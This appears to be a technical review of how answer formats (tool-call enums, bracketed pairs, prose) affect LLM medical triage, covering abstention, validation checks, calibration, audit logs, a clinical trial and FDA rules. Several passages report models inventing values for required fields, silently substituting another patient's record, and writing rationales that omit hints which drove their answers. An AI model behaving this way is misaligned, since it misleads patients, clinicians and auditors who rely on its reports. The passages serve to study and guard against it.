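All three methods are correlational, so they can show what information is present in a model at some point, but not whether the model uses it to choose its answer. When the researchers changed the features linked to the format in Gemma 3 4B, only 0 to 2 of its 60 answers changed. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) describes a similar problem in another triage test, where the models' internal states separated dangerous cases from safe ones almost perfectly, but their answers were far less accurate. Of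 four methods for correcting the answers from inside the model, only one fixed more errors than it caused, and it corrected fewer than a quarter of the missed hazards.

### Shuffled letters and answers that wait for more information

Two simpler checks by Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues are more useful to a developer. In one, they tried all 23 other ways of pairing the four letters with the four pieces of advice, so that "see a doctor within 24–48 hours" might be A or D. Gemma 3 4B's accuracy rose from 55.0% to 69.8%, close to its accuracy when it answered in prose. The other two models' accuracy fell by 2 to 3 points.

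With the original pairing of letters and advice, Gemma 3 4B was right only in prose in 14 cases. In all 14, it had chosen B, a doctor's visit in the next few weeks, when the right answer was C. After shuffling, its choices followed the advice more than the letter, so it didn't simply favour B. The researchers think the original pairing combined badly with a preference for certain advice. Relabelling the options removed most of the gap without changing the medical content.

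The other check looked for prose answers that didn't commit to a level. When the judges could label an answer "deferred", both used the label for four of Gemma 3 12B's 60 answers, two of Qwen's and none of Gemma 3 4B's. For example, for a patient with symptoms of high blood pressure, Gemma 3 12B recommended the emergency room for a reading above 180/120, a clinic the same or next day for 140–180, and a visit within one to two weeks for anything lower.

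Both judges had only four letters to choose from and marked this answer as B, which didn't record its advice about the emergency room. The paper states that all four of Gemma 3 12B's deferred answers still counted as right, but if the judges chose B, this one can't have, because only C and D were accepted. In any case, four answers out of 60 are too few to explain most of the difference between the formats. A doctor judged three of the four deferrals appropriate.

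The keyword search in the replication found conditional advice in 60% of answers, but it counted any answer with a condition, even if the model also committed to a severity level. The judges here used "deferred" only when the model didn't commit to one. The models also differed, so the two rates don't contradict each other.

### What applies to a severity enum

None of these studies tested a tool call, but their forced letters, like a severity enum, require the model to commit to one value from a short list. The same loss of conditional advice should therefore occur with a submit tool whenever severity is the only field that can hold the recommendation, and with the bracketed pair, which has the same fixed list.

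The direction of the errors is less certain. In *AcuityBench* and the replication, models that chose from a list under-triaged less than models that answered in prose, which a judge then classified. A service that moves from free-text advice to a fixed list might therefore see more false alarms and fewer missed emergencies, but the first study's asthma case shows that the opposite can happen.

Other findings may not carry over:

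- **Letters and words.** An enum can use names such as "A&E" instead of letters, which removes the arbitrary pairing that seems to have confused Gemma 3 4B. The order of the values could still matter, and a developer can test this by shuffling them.
- **The position of the instructions.** In the follow-up study, the models read the patient's message before the list of options. Providers usually insert a tool's schema before the message, so the list could affect how a model processes the case from the start.
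- **Room for an explanation.** The letter-only format banned explanations, while a submit tool can have a rationale field.

The replication's nearest equivalent to a submit tool was a small extra test with a long prompt. The models had to separate how serious a condition might be from how soon the patient needed care, then give a rationale and one of four named levels, such as `ED_NOW`. GPT-5.3 Instant was right in 90.0% of its answers, compared with 86.7% when it gave only a letter. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 66.7%. Each model answered each case only once, and the long instructions may have affected accuracy more than the named levels did, but the results suggest no single wording suits every model. The team also had to correct its parser, which had misread formatted answers and recorded levels that were too urgent.

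Developers can keep conditional advice by giving it fields of its own. Suppose a patient with type 1 diabetes writes that she is very thirsty and feels slightly sick. The arguments of the tool call could be:

```
{
  "rationale": "Type 1 diabetes with thirst and nausea:
                possible ketoacidosis.",
  "severity": "Urgent Primary Care",
  "escalate_to": "A&E",
  "escalate_if": "Ketones are raised, or she cannot
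                  check them now."
}
```

The severity field alone would show that the patient can wait for a GP appointment later today. The two extra fields let the software ask her about her ketones immediately and treat the message as an emergency until she replies. This is manageable if few answers contain a condition, but if 60% do, as in the replication, treating them all as emergencies would overwhelm the nurses who handle the urgent queue. The service would then need rules for which conditions can wait.

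## Valid answers that are wrong or should have been withheld

In a 2026 audit of Japanese self-triage advice, 99.5% of a model's outputs were valid, but nearly every answer to an urgent case recommended too little care. When a model doesn't have enough information to answer, a required field makes it more likely to fill in something anyway.

### Valid, consistent and wrong

In *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, Harada (2026) tested the 2024 model GPT-4o-mini on scenarios with invented patients. The model had to return JSON with a main action, its timing, reasons, a confidence level, and what to do if the symptoms got worse. The main action came from a list of ten, from A0 (wait and rest) to A9 (call an ambulance). Harada set an acceptable range of actions for each scenario before the test. In most of the urgent "red-flag" scenarios, only A8 (go to an emergency department)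 and A9 were acceptable.

The audit had a mild, an intermediate and an urgent set, each with 24 pairings of a patient and a scenario. The model answered every pairing repeatedly under two prompts, one of which described the patient in a short narrative and the other in a list of attributes. These are the results for the urgent set:

| Setting | Under-triage: narrative / list | Agreement between runs: narrative / list |
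|---|---|---|
| JSON requested in prompt, low randomness | 100% / 100% | 0.91 / 0.93 |
| JSON requested in prompt, high randomness | 100% / 99.7% | 0.44 / 0.46 |
| Enforced schema, high randomness | 100% / 100% | Generally higher than without the schema |

Agreement is the share of runs in which the model recommended its most common action for a patient. Lowering the randomness of the model's output roughly doubled agreement, but the model then gave unsafe advice more consistently. Its most common answer was self-care for a sudden severe headache, for swollen lips with throat discomfort, and for bleeding that was hard to stop.

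The other fields sometimes looked more reassuring. The model often told the patient to act immediately, even when the action was self-care. Its advice for worsening symptoms was often too mild, and enforcing the schema made this more common in some conditions.

The model made no serious errors in the mild and intermediate sets, but any answer from A0 to A7 was acceptable in those sets, so a program that always answered "self-care" would also have had a perfect score. All 18 of the audit's unusable outputs came from the urgent set, where 1,422 of the 1,440 planned answers were valid.

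The prompts may explain much of the under-triage. They had the model act as a layperson, and the listed actions were things people commonly do, including asking family or searching online. The model may have predicted what a patient would do instead of what they should do. Because of this possibility, and because no clinician reviewed the acceptable ranges, the 100% is a poor estimate of the model's medical ability. The result still shows that a system can pass every format check while failing almost every urgent case. The audit had no prose condition, so it can't show whether free text would have been safer.

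Current models do much better, but they still give valid answers that miss serious illness. *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* (2026), a benchmark from the clinical software company Cortico Health Technologies, tested 20 models on the same 900 invented GP patients. Only 2 of the 18,000 answers remained unreadable after a retry. The models missed between 1.9% (Claude Opus 5.5) and 49.4% (Llama 3.1 8B) of the serious cases. Claude Opus 5.5 also escalated 27.7% of the patients who needed only routine care.

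### Required fields and missing information

Suppose a patient sends this message, but the photo fails to upload:

> Photo of my rash attached. How soon does someone need to look at it?

The submit tool described earlier requires one of three severity levels. Any of the three would be a valid answer, even though the message gives no basis for choosing one.

Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, measured how models respond to this kind of pressure. The tests were not medical, but they varied the answer format while keeping the input and the question the same. In one test, thirteen models had to describe the public reaction to a social media post. The input gave the number of replies but not their text, so any description of their mood was an invention. The table shows how often the models invented one:

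| Model | Prose | JSON with an "insufficient evidence" option | JSON with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Nine open models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

Usman concludes that the form itself causes models to invent reactions. GPT-5.5's results strongly support this, but most of the other models' results don't. Seven of the nine open models already invented a reaction at least 88% of the time in prose, so required fields could add little. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead broke the format and explained in prose why it couldn't fill in the fields. Software that expects JSON would have recorded those 40 refusals as errors.

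The type of field also mattered. In a second test, GPT-5.5 had to summarise customer calls that had no transcript. It invented a value for the customer's mood, an enum field, in all 20 cases, but in the open text field for a quotation it wrote that no quote was available. With the missing photo, a submit tool could similarly receive "no photo received" in the rationale field and "Self-care" in the severity field, and a queue sorted only by severity would then put the patient at the bottom.

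A warning in the prompt may not help. Usman told six models not to guess the mood, but when fields were required, the instruction made no difference for four of them, though each model had only ten trials.

*SO-Bench* (2025), a non-medical test of extracting data from images, tells models to use the first permitted value when they can't find the information for a required enum field and the schema has no default. In the submit tool's schema, the first permitted severity level is "Self-care".

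### Four ways to withhold an answer

Developers can give the model a way out in either format. Here is how four of them would handle the missing photo:

| Way out | Tool call | Plain text | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A value for "inconclusive" | `severity: "inconclusive"` | `(rash, inconclusive)` | The model picks an ordinary level anyway |
| An empty field | `severity: null` | `(rash, )` | Software sorts the blank as the lowest urgency |
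| A request for information | `ask_patient("Please resend the photo")` | `QUESTION: Please resend the photo` | An urgent patient waits for a question |
| No submission | An ordinary reply and no call | A reply outside the pattern | It looks the same as a formatting failure |

How a model may withhold an answer can differ between output fields. Chan and colleagues allowed "inconclusive" for the condition but not for the severity level, which is often reasonable because a doctor can know that chest pain is urgent before knowing its cause. A service that forces the model to call the submit tool can't also let it withhold an answer by making no call, so it needs one of the other three options.

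Models should have an explicit option to abstain. *Depth and Autonomy* (2025), a study of language models in social science, tested how many pieces of "evidence" a model would list when it could only make them up. Allowed to list 0 to 10 items, the model averaged 5.3 over 50 runs. When the prompt added an explicit option to abstain, the model listed none in all 50 runs.

The wording of an option to withhold an answer also matters. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, removed the right answer from multiple-choice medical questions and replaced it with an option that let the model avoid choosing a wrong one. On difficult published cases, GPT-5.2 chose this option more than 50% of the time when it was "None of the above", 25% when it was "I don't know" and 20% when it was "I need assistance", the option closest to passing the case to a nurse. Otherwise it picked a wrong answer. The three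 options don't mean quite the same thing, since a model may be able to rule out every listed disease without being unsure.

Adding an "I don't know" option doesn't necessarily reduce wrong answers. When Guo and colleagues offered it alongside "None of the above", the 17 models chose it in only 5% to 9% of cases on average, depending on the set of questions, and picked a wrong answer in 52% to 71%. For GPT-5.2 on the difficult cases, adding the option raised wrong answers by 3 points when the model answered directly and lowered them by 6 when it reasoned step by step.

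### Whether models withhold answers when they should

A brain-scan experiment comes close to the missing photo. Khoramfar, Dousti and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations*, used MRI scans from 90 patients who had either glioblastoma, a tumour that starts in the brain, or a metastasis, a tumour that has spread there from elsewhere. They removed every slice on which experts had marked the tumour or the swelling around it. The models could answer GBM, MET or UNSURE, and the prompt told them to choose UNSURE if the evidence was insufficient. The table shows how often they named a tumour anyway, on two kinds of scan:

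| Model | T1 scans with contrast dye | T2 scans |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | 76.1% | 27.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.9% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 31.1% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 26.7% | 10.0% |

A neuroradiologist who did not know the diagnoses reviewed 30 of the reduced scans and chose UNSURE for all of them. The models responded to the missing slices to some extent. Gemini never chose UNSURE on the complete T1 scans, but chose it for 41.1% of the reduced ones. More explicit guidance to abstain lowered GPT-5.4's rate of unsupported diagnoses on T1 scans from 26.7% to 20.0%. This guidance is worth adding because it hardly affected the model's answers on complete scans.

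All the models answered in JSON, so the experiment can't show whether they would have been more cautious in prose. But when Khoramfar and colleagues reversed only the order of the two tumours in the output schema, up to 11.1% of GPT-5.4's answers on the complete scans changed.

In text-only diagnosis, models also abstain rarely. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ROUNDS*, gave seven models 1,035 cases over several turns and let them end with either a diagnosis or the word ABSTAIN. They abstained in 0.2% to 11.9% of cases. The two extremes and GPT-5-mini show how many wrong answers remained:

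| Model | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 72.9% | 5.3% | 21.8% |
| MedGemma-27B | 61.4% | 11.9% | 26.7% |
| Med42-70B | 58.4% | 0.2% | 41.4% |

The prompt partly explains these low rates, because it told the models not to abstain merely because a case was difficult. The cases also contained all their evidence, so a wrong diagnosis didn't always mean that the model should have abstained. The effect of misleading opinion was more worrying. When the researchers then told the models that experienced clinicians favoured a particular wrong diagnosis, without adding any medical facts, GPT-5-mini changed 116 right answers to wrong ones and only 43 to abstentions.

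*ROUNDS* also reports that average accuracy fell from 76.9% to 57.0% when models had to diagnose without answer options. Models answered in JSON when given options and in plain text otherwise, but the drop is weak evidence of a format effect because recognising a disease on a list is easier than naming it unaided.

A model that uses tools can also err by making a call it shouldn't. In *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026) tested an assistant that answers clinicians' questions about a program that predicts heart disease. For each question, the model returns JSON with a text reply and a list of functions to run, which can be empty. Six models followed this schema 98.5% to 100% of the time, but when the list should have been empty, they left it empty only 67.0% to 91.8% of the time.

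In a study by Barbu and colleagues, some questions left out the patient's number. GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash sometimes filled in patient 0 or 1 without telling the user, so a clinician could have received a valid explanation of someone else's risk. Models also retrieved patient data in response to questions about treatment, which the assistant couldn't answer. All six models used the same JSON format, and none used its provider's own tool-call feature, so the study doesn't compare formats.

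Models may be better at asking for a missing detail than at recognising that they have no suitable tool. In an example from *Calibration is the Bottleneck* (2026), a non-medical study, a user told Qwen3-8B to fill up a car but gave no amount, and the model asked how many litres. When the researchers removed the refuelling tool and the user asked the model to refuel and start the engine, it started the engine without mentioning the fuel. This suggests that a tool for asking the patient could work well when a photo is missing, but that messages outside the service's scope need a separate option.

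### Checking whether the condition and severity agree

Since models often don't use the options they are given for withholding an answer, the application needs its own checks on valid answers. The simplest is a table that gives each condition a minimum severity level. If the minimum for cellulitis is Urgent Primary Care, the software can reject `(cellulitis, Self-care)`. This check works equally well for a tool call and a bracketed pair. With free prose, a judge would first have to extract both values.

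The check misses answers that are wrong in both fields but consistent, such as `(insect bite, Self-care)` for the spreading infection on the shin. It also treats a condition as equally urgent in every patient. Cortico Health Technologies originally labelled its test cases this way, with one severity per condition. When it compared 142 of the labels with a reference based on medical literature, 37 differed, 25 of them because of this method. For example, anaemia counted as benign even in a patient who took a blood thinner and had black stools, a sign of internal bleeding.

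Agreement between other fields can be just as misleading. Harada checked whether the advice for worsening symptoms was at least as urgent as the main action. Most answers passed, including in the urgent set, because a mild main action passes if the advice for worsening symptoms is slightly stronger.

### Red-flag rules

A red-flag rule begins with the patient's symptoms rather than the model's answer. If the patient reports vomiting blood and the model returns "Self-care", the software holds the answer and alerts a nurse. The answer format hardly matters because the software only needs to compare the severity level. The software could also alert the nurse before the model has answered.

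*MedSafe-Dx* replaced its old labels with rules of this kind, each with a medical source. One rule covers black stools or vomiting blood, and another covers coughing up blood in patients who are at least 40 or have a risk factor for tuberculosis. The developers settled the rules before testing them on new cases. The first round of testing failed three of its criteria. After the developers set aside one troublesome group of cases, the rules agreed with the reference on 196 of 203 cases in a second round. They then dropped a rule for possible pregnancy with faintness or breathlessness, which had agreed in only 7 of 9 cases.

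Those figures probably overstate how well the rules work. Two AI models that the benchmark also ranks wrote the reference, and clinicians are still checking it. The benchmark also leaves out cases that the rules can't settle, and these are harder. In the earlier audit, 27.0% of model answers on the excluded cases were unsafe according to the reference, compared with 14.8% on the others.

A live service would have further problems. The *MedSafe-Dx* rules work on coded symptoms, while a patient may write "my poo looks like tar" or "no blood, thank goodness", and the software has to interpret both correctly. Rules also miss combinations that nobody wrote down. The patient with a sore calf and breathlessness after a flight needed A&E, but the closest *MedSafe-Dx* rules require one-sided leg swelling or chest pain, and he mentioned neither. (The benchmark was able to mark such cases as serious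 in another way, because it knew each invented patient's true condition.)

### Running the model several times

Another check is to run the model several times on the same message and send the message to a nurse if the answers differ. Both formats allow this, but values from a fixed list are easy to compare, while prose answers need a judge to compare them. If the judge is inconsistent, it could report disagreement between answers that actually agree.

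As with retries, repetition helps only with errors that vary from run to run. Suppose a model chooses between two levels in five independent runs, and the service uses the more common answer. If the model is wrong in 30% of runs for a particular patient, the majority will be wrong about 16% of the time, but if it is wrong in 90% of runs, the majority will be wrong over 99% of the time.

Harada's urgent set is an extreme case of the second kind. At low randomness, the runs mostly agreed, so the check would have passed many unsafe answers. At high randomness, the runs often disagreed, which could have triggered a review, but a majority vote would still have resulted in an action that was too mild, because the action was too mild in nearly every run.

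### Comparing confidence with outcomes

Developers can request a confidence score through a schema field or a text pattern, but the score is useful only if they compare it with outcomes. Among answers marked 90% confident, about 90% should turn out to be right. If only 70% are, the service can't treat a score of 90% as a reason to skip a review.

Conformal prediction is a stricter method, which uses the model's token probabilities instead of a number it writes. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, applied it to multiple-choice medical questions. The simpler of their two versions gives each possible answer a score:

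**s(x, y) = 1 − p(y | x)**

Here p(y | x) is the probability that the model assigns to answer y for case x. Developers calculate this score for the right answer to each case in a set where the answers are known, then find a threshold q such that about 90% of the scores are at or below it. For a new case, they keep every answer whose score is at most q. If the new cases resemble the old ones, the answers they keep will include the right one at least about 90% of the time.

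Suppose q is 0.80, so the software keeps every severity level with a probability of at least 0.20:

| Patient | Self-care | Urgent Primary Care | A&E | Levels kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 | Urgent Primary Care |
| Second | 0.08 | 0.62 | 0.30 | Urgent Primary Care, A&E |

The service could accept the first answer and send the second to a nurse. Without this check, both patients would have the same level in the queue.

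The 90% figure is an average over all patients, so it can hide failures in emergencies. If 50 of 1,000 patients need A&E, the method could still reach 90% by including the right level for 900 of the other 950 and none of the 50. A separate threshold for emergencies would help, but setting one requires enough emergencies with known outcomes. Confident errors will also pass, such as when a model gives "Self-care" a probability of 0.95 for a patient with a stroke.

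The method works with both tool calls and plain text if the answer comes from a fixed list and the developer can see the probabilities. OpenAI doesn't provide them for its reasoning models, so Machcha and colleagues left those models out of this part of their study. With constrained decoding, developers should use the model's original probabilities rather than the rescaled ones.

The study also found that adding an abstention option generally increased the models' uncertainty much more than deleting a key fact from the question did. A service that adds "inconclusive" to its list may therefore get more cautious answers overall without getting them for the patients whose information is missing. Developers can test for this by deleting important details from some messages and checking whether the model chooses "inconclusive" more often than it does for the complete versions.

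## What clinicians and auditors can check in each format

Automated checks catch only some bad answers, so people have to find the rest. A clinician judges one recommendation at a time. Software sorts or holds back every message that arrives, and an auditor looks for errors that only become visible across thousands of patients. Each of them needs something different from the model's output:

| Who is checking | Named fields | Prose |
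|---|---|---|
| Clinician, one patient | The severity level at a glance, but reasons only if the schema has room for them | Reasons, doubts and conditions, such as "if you become shivery, go to A&E" |
| Software, every message | Can sort, alert and block directly | Needs a parser or a judge first |
| Auditor, thousands of patients | Can count levels and compare them over time | Can find out why single answers went wrong, but needs a parser or a judge to count them |

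A tool call can serve all three because a field can hold a sentence of prose. The bracketed pair alone gives a clinician almost nothing to check.

### A colour, a reason and an action

AI Consult, Penda Health's tool for its clinicians in Nairobi, combines fields and prose in live care. Korom and colleagues describe how it works. When a clinician finishes a part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medications, and moves on, the record software sends the notes to GPT-4o. The model returns its colour, reason and action as JSON, as in this real alert with the text shortened:

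```
{
  "Response": [{
    "Severity": "Red",
    "Reason": "Haemoglobin 9.9 and small red cells, but
               no anaemia in the diagnosis."
  }],
  "Recommendations": [{
    "Severity": "Red",
    "Action": "Add anaemia and look for its cause."
  }]
}
```

The software uses only the colour to decide what the clinician sees, and only a red rating interrupts them. If the model finds a dangerous mistake but rates it yellow, the clinician may never click the bell to read the explanation, however good it is.

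A written reason helps a clinician check the facts that the model used, but doesn't help them notice the ones it left out. The patient in this example was a two-year-old who had been vomiting. The clinician had diagnosed bacterial tonsillitis, and added iron deficiency anaemia after the alert. The alert's reason included both blood results, so the clinician could check them in seconds. But the alert didn't mention the child's negative strep test, which was relevant to the original diagnosis, and bacterial tonsillitis stayed in the record.

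Penda had to adjust the thresholds for each colour so that clinicians wouldn't start ignoring the alerts. In early tests, the model returned red too often for gaps in the patient's history, so the team made that rule more lenient. They also added the green tick because clinicians had been waiting to see whether an alert would appear.

### Fewer errors, once clinicians paid attention

Penda tested AI Consult from 30 January to 18 April 2025 by randomly giving half the clinicians at each of 15 clinics access to it. For the other half, the software ran the model and stored its answers without showing them. The analysis covered 20,589 visits to 57 clinicians with the tool and 18,990 visits to 49 clinicians without it. A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, then rated the records of 5,666 visits. These are the results after a one-month introductory period:

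| Type of error | Relative reduction with AI Consult | Visits per error avoided |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 31.8% | 11.3 |
| Investigations | 10.3% | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 13.9 |

The reduction for investigations is the least certain, because it lost statistical significance after adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics. The physicians rated only the records, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so part of the improvement in history-taking may be better documentation. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. OpenAI, whose model Penda used, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

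The study compared having AI Consult with not having it, so it can't show whether the JSON fields helped. Clinicians might have done just as well with the same advice in a paragraph. But the fields did let the researchers check whether the colours meant anything. They compared the final colour for each part of a visit with the physicians' ratings:

| Final colour | Diagnosis errors | Treatment errors | Investigation errors |
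|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% | 29.4% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% | 32.5% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% | 30.7% |

The colours tracked errors in diagnosis and treatment fairly well, but had no clear link with errors in investigations. A third of visits with a green tick for treatment still had a treatment error, so clinicians shouldn't take green as approval.

Penda also used the colours to measure whether clinicians acted on alerts. Its "left in red" rate is the share of visits where the last answer in at least one category was still red. The rate was initially 35–40% in both groups, so clinicians who could see the alerts resolved barely more problems than those who couldn't. Penda then made the software faster, coached clinicians, and showed them how their rates compared with their colleagues'. The rate fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the other.

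A low rate shows that clinicians met the model's criteria, which isn't always the same as giving good care. A clinician who rightly ignores a red alert raises the rate. One clinician complained that the tool flagged injections as red even when the notes recorded that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep any medicine down. An auditor would have to read the reason and the notes to tell a justified decision from carelessness.

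Penda's staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, seven of them in the AI group. Reviewers found no case in which AI Consult's advice had caused harm. Twelve reports are too few to rule out rare harms, and staff can only report problems they notice.

One report concerned an infant who died after coming in with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. AI Consult had generated several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. The reviewers couldn't tell whether the clinician had seen them, because the software didn't yet record acknowledgements or display red alerts reliably.

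### What a log has to record

To investigate a case like the infant's, an auditor needs a record of what the clinician saw and did, as well as the model's output. A log entry for the shin message might look like this:

```
{
  "received": "09:14",
  "model": "triage-model-3",
  "prompt_version": 12,
  "original_output": "(cellulitis, Urgent Primary Care)",
  "stored_severity": "Urgent Primary Care",
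  "shown_to_nurse": "09:15",
  "opened_by_nurse": null,
  "nurse_decision": null
}
```

The last two values show that no nurse has opened the message yet. The model answered in plain text here, so a service can keep a good log without tool calls, but it needs to store the original output beside the parsed value.

The prompt version matters because it defines what each level means. One of Penda's prompts is inconsistent about patients with breathing problems whose breathing rate or oxygen level is missing from the notes. The list of thresholds puts them under yellow, but a later rule makes them red. An auditor who saw similar patients getting different colours could easily blame the model if the log didn't identify the prompt.

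Penda's managers could view the input, the colour and the final notes for more than 8,000 model calls a day. Reading them all at one minute each would take over 133 hours, so they needed the colours to decide which ones to read. With prose alone, they would have needed a judge to classify every answer first. If the share of skin infections rated Self-care doubled after a model update, an auditor could detect the change by counting ratings, but would still have to read the messages and reasons to find out why.

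It is harder to say how much easier structured output makes an audit. Yan, Zhang and colleagues, in *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, published in July 2026, set out to assess "auditability" in a system that recommends treatment for strokes. The system summarises the patient's record, reasons through four steps, and picks one of four options, such as a clot-dissolving drug. The team compared it with the same models answering in free text:

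| Average across models | Free text | Structured system |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with invented content | 33.6% | 20.6% |
| Outputs with omissions | 38.5% | 24.5% |
| Safety rating (out of 5) | 3.70 | 4.01 |

Yan and colleagues conclude that the structured outputs are more auditable, but their main results don't measure this separately. None of the three figures shows whether an auditor could trace a wrong recommendation to its cause more quickly or more often with structured outputs. A direct test would give auditors a set of known errors in both formats and record how many they found and how long it took.

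The structured system also differed from free text in its summary and reasoning steps, so the improvement can't be attributed to the fixed options alone. When the team varied only the answer format, fixed options raised accuracy by 3.8 percentage points for treatment but lowered it by 5.1 points for classifying the cause of the stroke. A program graded the free-text answers, and its errors may have affected both figures.

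### When patients have to find the advice themselves

In the Penda and stroke studies, trained clinicians read the output. Members of the public may have much more trouble picking the important advice out of a conversation, as Bean, Payne and colleagues found in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave 1,298 people in the UK invented medical scenarios and asked them to name the possible conditions and choose one of five levels of care, from self-care to an ambulance. Some participants chatted with GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

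When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, worse than the control group. These participants chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about the same as the control group, while the models alone did so in 56.3%.

In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important details. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model, but participants often didn't include it in their final answers.

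A submit tool could help with the second problem by showing the patient one clear level of care at the end of the chat, but it couldn't supply symptoms the patient never mentioned. It would also need to be selective, because only 34.0% of the conditions the models mentioned were correct. Participants had to choose among about two suggestions per conversation, and only slightly more of the conditions on their final lists were correct (38.7%).

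Fields would also make it easier to find inconsistent advice. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one reply recommended emergency care and the other recommended lying down in a dark room. The researchers found this pair by reading the conversations. If each conversation had ended with a severity level, software could have flagged the pair by comparing levels for similar messages.

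### Whether the stated reason is the real one

A rationale field contains the model's explanation of its answer, which may not describe what led to that answer. AI Consult's JSON puts the severity colour before the reason, and GPT-4o has no separate reasoning stage, so the colour is already fixed when the model begins to write the reason. The reason may still describe the facts that influenced the colour, but the format doesn't ensure this.

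A rationale written before the answer can influence it, but can still leave out something that affected the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that an expert favoured a particular option. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The questions weren't clinical and both models date from early 2025, so current rates may differ. In triage, a remark such as "my mum says it's just a bite" could act as a hint. A model could choose Self-care because of that remark but give a rationale that discusses only the skin.

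Clinicians can still use a rationale as a list of claims to check. Yan and colleagues describe a stroke case in which the model picked out the relevant details but then invented others and recommended the wrong treatment. A doctor who knew the patient could have spotted the invented details in the reasoning, but a treatment code alone would not have shown them.

An auditor can get better evidence of what drives the answers by changing the input. For example, they could delete the mother's remark from 200 messages, run the model again, and check whether more severity levels change than when they rerun the unaltered messages.

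### Whether tidy output invites too much trust

A severity level in a coloured box looks equally certain whether or not the model nearly chose another level. Prose can express doubt, so clinicians might question it more readily, but a fluent paragraph can also be persuasive.

Doctors sometimes follow wrong advice from language models. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave one group of physicians correct advice and another group advice with deliberate errors in half the cases. The second group scored about 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the first. The trial didn't compare fields with prose, so it can't show whether either format makes the problem worse.

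The Penda and stroke studies don't settle this either. At Penda, clinicians initially paid too little attention to the alerts rather than trusting them too much. In the stroke study, physicians made the right treatment decision 88.6% of the time with the model's output and 73.1% without it, but they received the recommendation and the reasoning together. The size of that trial is also unclear. According to the methods, one physician judged each of the 161 patients, but a confidence interval that narrow would require about 2,000 decisions, or roughly 12 physicians each judging every patient.

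A better experiment would show clinicians the same advice in both formats, with some of it deliberately wrong, and measure how often they follow each kind. Suppose the results were:

| Format | Clinicians follow right advice | Clinicians follow wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Fields | 95% | 60% |
| Prose | 90% | 40% |

Fields clearly lead to more over-reliance here, but which format leads to better decisions depends on how often the model is right. The following figures assume that rejecting wrong advice leads to the right decision and rejecting right advice leads to a wrong one. If the model is right 90% of the time, clinicians decide correctly in 89.5% of cases with fields (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.40) and 87.0% with prose (0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.60). If it is right only 70% of the time, they decide correctly more often with prose (81.0%) than with fields (78.5%). The two formats give equal results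 when the model is right 80% of the time.

This calculation treats all errors as equally serious. A service might reasonably prefer prose, even with a very accurate model, if most of the wrong advice that clinicians followed concerned emergencies.

### US rules on decision support

Under US law, some software that advises clinicians isn't a medical device, so device regulation doesn't apply to it. To qualify, the software must meet four criteria, two of which depend partly on the form of its output. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains the criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, reissued on 29 January 2026.

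Criterion 3 covers software that gives health professionals recommendations to consider. A ranked or unranked list of options can meet it, but a "specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive" can't. FDA doesn't intend to enforce its device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. For example, this exception covers software that assigns a patient with chronic low back pain to a single care pathway, but not software that does the same for acute back pain after an injury, when the patient may need immediate treatment.

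Criterion 4 requires that the professional be able to independently review the basis for a recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended use, the patient population, the required inputs and, in plain language, how the developers built and validated the algorithm. A rationale field could help a clinician review a particular answer, but it wouldn't provide this information about the product.

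Urgency makes Criterion 4 harder to meet. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support CDS software guidance* (2026), which covers a version of the guidance issued earlier in January, explains that FDA doubts whether professionals can independently review the basis for a recommendation when a decision is time-critical. FDA didn't define "time-critical" in that version. According to an article in the National Law Review, FDA also considers how automated the software is.

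The tool call and the bracketed pair would probably have the same legal status for the shin message. If the answer goes straight to the patient, the software is a device in either format, because the exemption covers only advice to professionals. If it goes to a nurse, a single severity level looks like a specific output, and "today" may well count as time-critical. A ranked list of next steps with reasons would fit Criterion 3 better, and a model could return one as fields or as prose.

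General chatbots can also give the kind of advice that the FDA regulates. In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (*npj Digital Medicine*), Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) found that GPT-4 and Llama 3 readily did so, including in emergencies. Developers therefore can't assume that answering in ordinary prose keeps a model outside the device rules.

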